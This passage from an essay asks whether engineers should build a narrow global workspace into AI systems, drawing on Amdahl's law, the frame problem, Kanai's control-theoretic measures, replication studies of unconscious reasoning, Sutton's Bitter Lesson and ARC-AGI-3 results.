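| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 20 |

If the serial steps run at their original speed, adding processors can never make the task more than ten times as fast. Going from 100 processors to 1,000 increases the speed by only 8%, while keeping 100 processors and doubling the speed of the serial steps increases it by 85%.

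This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of intelligent behaviour is serial, and the law describes how quickly a machine finishes a task it can already do. The law also treats the serial part purely as a source of delay. An engineer who took it literally would try to make that part shorter or faster, and would have no reason to make it narrow.

### Finding relevant knowledge without searching all of it

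In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) make a more specific argument for a workspace. They ask how a mind finds the relevant knowledge when anything it knows might matter.

The frame problem began in 1969 as a puzzle about logic. A programmer who told a robot that painting a chair changes its colour also had to tell it that the chair keeps its shape and that the neighbour's cat stays asleep. Researchers had largely solved this version by the end of the 1990s, but by then philosophers had found a broader problem in it. Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch an object from a room with a bomb. Both are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. A second robot tries to work out every consequence of moving the wagon. It has just proved that the walls will keep their colour, and is starting a proof about how often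 the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers program a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it blows up while adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that cognitive science could not explain this kind of thinking, especially reasoning by analogy, because a person's knowledge is far too large to search. Shanahan and Baars reply that size alone is not an obstacle. A computer can find an entry in a sorted index of a billion items with about 30 comparisons. But the brain has no such index, so they propose that the specialist processes themselves determine what is relevant.

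Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. Fodor's account suggests a central process that checks whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on down a very long list. In a global workspace, modules constantly look for their own shapes in parallel, and the elephant module competes for the workspace when it finds a match. Dennett's robot could use a module that tracks the bomb. Once the workspace had broadcast the plan to pull the wagon, this module would work out that the bomb would move too, and its warning would compete for entry without the robot having to consider the walls first.

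Shanahan and Baars support the proposal with computer models of analogy. Such a model has to retrieve a similar situation from memory and then map its parts onto the present one. They compare three:

- ARCS links the present situation to many candidates in memory through a network of constraints. In the worst case, building the network takes work proportional to *n*²*m*⁴, where *n* is the number of candidates and *m* is the size of the largest situation. Doubling the number of memories therefore quadruples the work.
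- MAC/FAC gives each memory its own matcher. With enough matchers running in parallel, the time to compare them all does not grow with the number of memories.
- LISA also retrieves in parallel, but it maps one small proposition at a time through a limited working memory. Shanahan and Baars consider it arguably the most accurate model of how people reason by analogy.

They see LISA as a close match for a global workspace, but concede that other parallel designs would fit MAC/FAC just as well. The models therefore support parallel retrieval more than they support a narrow channel. LISA's serial stage, like LIDA's attentional blink, makes the model more like a person. That is a success in psychology, but an engineer might not want to copy either feature.

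The proposal also leaves part of the relevance problem unsolved, because each module must now rate the importance of its own findings. In Bholani's router, for example, a warning about a broken payment tool could outrank a warning about a risky refund. A transformer's attention also retrieves information in parallel without a shared workspace, so the frame problem does not show that machines need one.

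### Conscious access and the speed of learning

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) connects the workspace to learning. It uses AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience, prior knowledge and built-in advantages. By this measure, a program that masters Go after millions of games may be less intelligent than a person who plays fairly well after a hundred.

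"On the Link Between Conscious Function and General Intelligence in Humans and Machines" argues that three theories of conscious access each describe something that would speed up learning. Global workspace theory describes a place to hold and combine a few pieces of information. Information generation theory, which Kanai and colleagues proposed in 2019, holds that people are aware of the output of an internal model of the world, and that the model can also simulate events that are not happening. Attention schema theory adds a model of the system's own attention, which helps the system adjust what it attends to.

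Juliani and colleagues illustrate how the three might work together with mental time travel, the ability to place oneself in a remembered or imagined situation and act in it. They distinguish four levels of experience from which an agent can learn:

1. In direct experience, the agent learns only from what is happening now.
2. In replay, it also learns from stored experiences. Rats appear to do this when the brain activity that accompanied a route through a maze recurs during rest.
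3. In preplay, it simulates what might happen next, but only in familiar surroundings and for its current needs.
4. In mental time travel, it simulates unfamiliar surroundings and tasks, including ones it might need later.

Someone who has played volleyball on a beach and basketball in a gym can imagine playing volleyball in the gym. The internal model generates the scene, the workspace holds the relevant parts and excludes the present surroundings, and the model of attention marks the scene as imaginary.

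Juliani and colleagues propose this combination but report no experiment that tests it. The workspace is only one of its three parts. They expect that an agent with a workspace and a model of its attention, but no way to generate experience, would need orders of magnitude more data than an agent with all three. On their account, adding only a workspace would still leave an agent far from general intelligence.

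### Adding specialists when specialists are not the bottleneck

The bottleneck argument undermines the case for parallel specialists, which are half of the design it is meant to support. If machines already do parallel processing well, copying the theory's specialists should gain little. In MIRROR's ablation, the threads added little to the running summary. This is consistent with the argument, though the threads were not a strong test of independent specialists.

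A defender can reply that specialists add abilities as well as speed. A camera, a calculator and a database give an agent information that it could not get reliably, or at all, by thinking for longer. Shanahan and Baars point out that a workspace also lets engineers add a process without changing the others, and keeps the system running when one fails. The Toulouse group found some of this flexibility in its attention mechanism, which accepted a new input without retraining.

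These are real advantages, but they come mostly from a common format. A language agent gets the same benefit when its tools exchange text. The objection is therefore strongest against scaffolds that give several copies of one model different instructions, because the copies share knowledge and blind spots. It is weaker against a robot with different kinds of sensors, where something has to combine signals that no single module can interpret.

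### Whether narrow thought is a biological cost

People may have a narrow stream of conscious thought because their brains can't manage a wider one. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed the speed of human behaviour. According to the summary in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they found that typing, movement, perception and memory tasks all proceed at roughly 10 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

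Typing shows how the calculation works. A fast typist typing 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with very many channels might eventually reach the speed of a phone call.

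If this slowness comes from biology, an engineer has no more reason to copy it than to copy the speed of neurons. But the estimate of 10 bits per second measures how fast people's choices affect the outcome of a task, not how much their workspace holds. A chess player who takes ten seconds to choose among 32 equally likely moves conveys 5 bits, a rate of half a bit per second, however much the player considered. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the workspace's capacity.

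Studies of multitasking test the channel more directly. People who practise two tasks together get much better at combining them. In 2009, Paul Dux, René Marois and colleagues reported scans of seven people over two weeks of this training. The tasks still used the same area of prefrontal cortex, but that area processed each one faster, so they interfered less. This result differs from the obvious explanation that practised tasks stop using the bottleneck. In terms of Amdahl's law, the training increased *k* instead of moving work into the parallel part.

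The result comes from a few people doing simple tasks, so it may not apply to skills that take years to learn. It suggests that the channel's slowness is a real disadvantage, which the brain reduces when it can. The brain might keep using a bottleneck because it is beneficial or because there is no other route, so the result does not show whether the channel's narrowness is also useful.

The attentional blink is less rigid than a fixed limit would predict. People who miss the second of two targets can often report three targets that appear in a row. They can also do better when they try to remember a whole short sequence than when they pick out particular items. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from selecting items rather than from how many the channel can carry. An engineer who gave a machine a fixed pause after every broadcast would handicap it based on a simplified account of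 the brain.

The main reply is that attending to a few things can make a learner more accurate. Juliani and colleagues note that reasoning over too many variables can make a system mistake coincidences for patterns. Suppose each irrelevant variable has an independent 5% chance of seeming to matter in a small dataset. A learner's chance of being misled by at least one variable rises from 23% if it considers five of them to 99% if it considers a hundred. Bengio's consciousness prior relies on much the same reasoning.

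The benefit should shrink as the amount of data grows, because coincidences become rarer. Juliani and colleagues themselves cite evidence that very large networks can overcome the overfitting seen in smaller ones. Among the workspaces that have been built, the best evidence for a limit is still Goyal and colleagues' bouncing-ball result, which comes from one small task.

Agents also have a practical reason to make some decisions one at a time. If one part of an agent books a flight for Tuesday while another books a hotel from Wednesday, the traveller has nowhere to sleep on Tuesday night. The agent has to settle the date before either part acts. But it can consider thousands of facts while making one decision at a time, so this is a reason to make those decisions in sequence, not to keep the workspace small.

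### What Kanai's formulation explains

A mathematical version of the theory might be able to derive a benefit from limited capacity. Kanai uses control theory, which studies how inputs change a system and how the system's state affects its outputs. He picks a group of nodes in a network as a candidate workspace, and treats the rest of the network as the source of its inputs and the destination of its outputs:

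*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *z*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *z*ₜ

Here *z* is the candidate's state, *u* is what it receives and *y* is what it sends. The matrix *B* describes how strongly the rest of the network drives each node in the candidate, *A* describes how the candidate's nodes affect one another from one step to the next, and *C* describes how they affect the rest of the network. The product *C* *A*ʲ *B* transforms a signal that enters the candidate, spends *j* extra steps inside and then leaves.

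Kanai collects these products over a window of time in one large matrix. The matrix's singular values measure the strengths of the separate routes through the candidate. Their sum, *Q*, breaks down into two factors:

*Q* = capacity × alignment.

Capacity is the largest total strength that the candidate's inputs and outputs would allow if they matched perfectly. Alignment is the share of this capacity that the candidate achieves, from 0 to 1.

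A candidate with two nodes shows why both factors matter. Suppose the first node only receives signals, the second only sends them, and no connection links the two. With *B* = (1, 0)ᵀ, *C* = (0, 1) and a window of one step, the capacity is 1. But *C* *B* = 0, so alignment and *Q* are both zero.

Kanai also measures the effective number of distinct routes and their breadth, meaning how widely they connect different pairs of modules. He multiplies *Q* by the number of routes per node and by the breadth to get an overall score. He tested this score on an artificial network of 64 nodes that contained a planted workspace of four nodes and several decoys.

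| Candidate | Capacity | Alignment | Distinct routes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted workspace | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.839 | 3.242 |
| Densely connected hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.668 |
| Two receivers and two senders | 2.775 | 0.145 | 2.961 | 0.245 |

The planted workspace ranked first of all 635,376 possible groups of four. The hub had many connections but sent everything along effectively one route. The receivers and senders had plenty of capacity but almost no alignment, like the pair in the small example.

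The formulation does not show that limited capacity is beneficial. The researcher chooses the candidate's size before calculating the score, and Kanai notes that the unadjusted score cannot identify the right size, because adding a useful node can increase capacity. For a fixed size, a candidate with many distinct routes scores higher than one that compresses everything into a single route. Kanai also says that his model does not explain how contents compete, why access is serial or how one content suppresses another. An engineer would need to understand these features before deciding how narrow to make a workspace.

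Kanai's results on monkeys give another reason not to equate strong connections with good coordination. He applied the measures to brain recordings from four macaques, both awake and under deep anaesthesia. For candidate groups of four recording sites, the overall score was about twice as high under anaesthesia. The signals had become stronger and more predictable, but alignment had fallen by about 9%. For this reason, Kanai recommends looking at the measures separately. He treats the analysis as a trial of the method, not a test of the theory.

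### How much people reason without awareness

The bottleneck argument also assumes that people need the conscious channel for flexible reasoning. If they could reason as well without it, engineers would have a weaker case for building one.

A well-known experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues seemed to show that people can make complex choices well without conscious thought. Students read about four cars, each described by twelve features, and then either thought about their choice for four minutes or solved anagrams. Of the distracted students, 60% chose the best car, compared with 22% of those who had thought about it and the 25% expected from guessing. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. Their analysis of earlier studies found that the reported benefit came mainly from small samples. The distracted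 students may also have thought about the cars while solving anagrams.

In 2012, Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported that people could solve sums such as 9 − 3 − 4 and understand short phrases without consciously seeing them. They showed these to one eye and used flickering patterns in the other eye to hide them. The finding would have contradicted Baars's claim that people can't combine separate pieces of information outside awareness. When Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data in 2018, they found only weak evidence for the effect. In the same year, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues reported that they could not replicate the result on phrases.

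Unconscious processes also do a great deal of work. Ian Waterman, who lost the sense of touch and position below his neck after an illness, had to relearn how to move by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement. If his attention lapsed, he could fall. Most people coordinate their movements unconsciously, which frees their conscious attention for other things.

Solutions also sometimes come to people after they have stopped thinking about a problem. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described discovery as conscious preparation, a break, a sudden idea and then conscious checking. Even if unconscious work during the break produces the idea, conscious work comes before and after it.

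On balance, the evidence favours workspace theorists. People can recognise, retrieve and control a great deal without awareness, but the best-known claims that they can also do new multi-step reasoning without it have not held up well. The negative results are not conclusive, since a stimulus weak enough to stay unconscious may also be too weak to start much processing. Similarly, removing Claude's J-space spared simple tasks but nearly eliminated two-step reasoning. Neither finding shows that a machine has to work this way, or that its designers would have to build the channel themselves.

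### Whether training at scale supplies the coordination

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers repeatedly build their own ideas about how people think into their systems. This helps at first, he wrote, but general methods that use more computing power eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition.

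The speech example comes from the 1970s, when the US Defense Department's research agency funded several competing systems for understanding speech. One was Hearsay-II, the best-known early blackboard system and an ancestor of the workspace. Harpy, which searched one large network of possible pronunciations, was the only system to meet all the programme's targets.

If Sutton's lesson applies to workspaces, training should produce whatever coordination a task requires. The J-space is some evidence for this, since it arose without anyone designing it. Engineers would then gain little by adding a workspace by hand, even if workspace theorists are right about what intelligence requires.

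A defender can reply that learning at scale has always involved design. People chose the transformer's attention mechanism and decided to let models reason in text before answering. Scale also requires data, which is scarce in robotics. Juliani and colleagues observed in 2022 that leading systems needed the equivalent of decades or centuries of human experience, and that a network trained on one Atari game could fall to chance performance when the task within that game changed. They presented built-in structure as a possible complement to scale rather than a replacement.

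More recent systems have weakened the claim that a missing workspace prevents machines from learning unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence. OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, using the Standard harness for both, and OpenAI has not attributed the gain to a designed workspace. The result doesn't fully meet the standard that Juliani and colleagues set, because Chollet's definition also takes into account how much experience a system needs beforehand, and Astra had an enormous amount of training before it was tested on the games.

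Serial reasoning does seem to have contributed. Astra generally scored higher on that harness when it reasoned for longer, though it did better with no reasoning than at the lowest reasoning effort. When a model reasons in text, each step becomes part of the input to the next, which provides the serial coordination that the bottleneck argument requires. But the model can reread thousands of earlier words at any step, so these scores are evidence for working in steps but not for limiting the steps to passing on only a little information.

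Some of the remaining limits may have little to do with coordination. The ARC-AGI-3 harness comparison showed how much a model can gain by keeping its earlier reasoning. Continual learning is a related difficulty, because a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. An agent that works out on Monday how a company files its invoices will know this on Tuesday only if it has stored what it learned. Longer notes help, but they are a poor substitute for the gradual improvement people get from practice.

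Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed at about 37% of its tasks. If its accuracy rose to 99.9% per step, it would succeed at about 90%, with no change in how its modules communicate.

A workspace could still help with these problems. LIDA uses its broadcast to select what to remember, and a monitor that reads a shared channel might catch a mistake before the next step depends on it. It is an open question whether either idea works better than ordinary notes and error checks.
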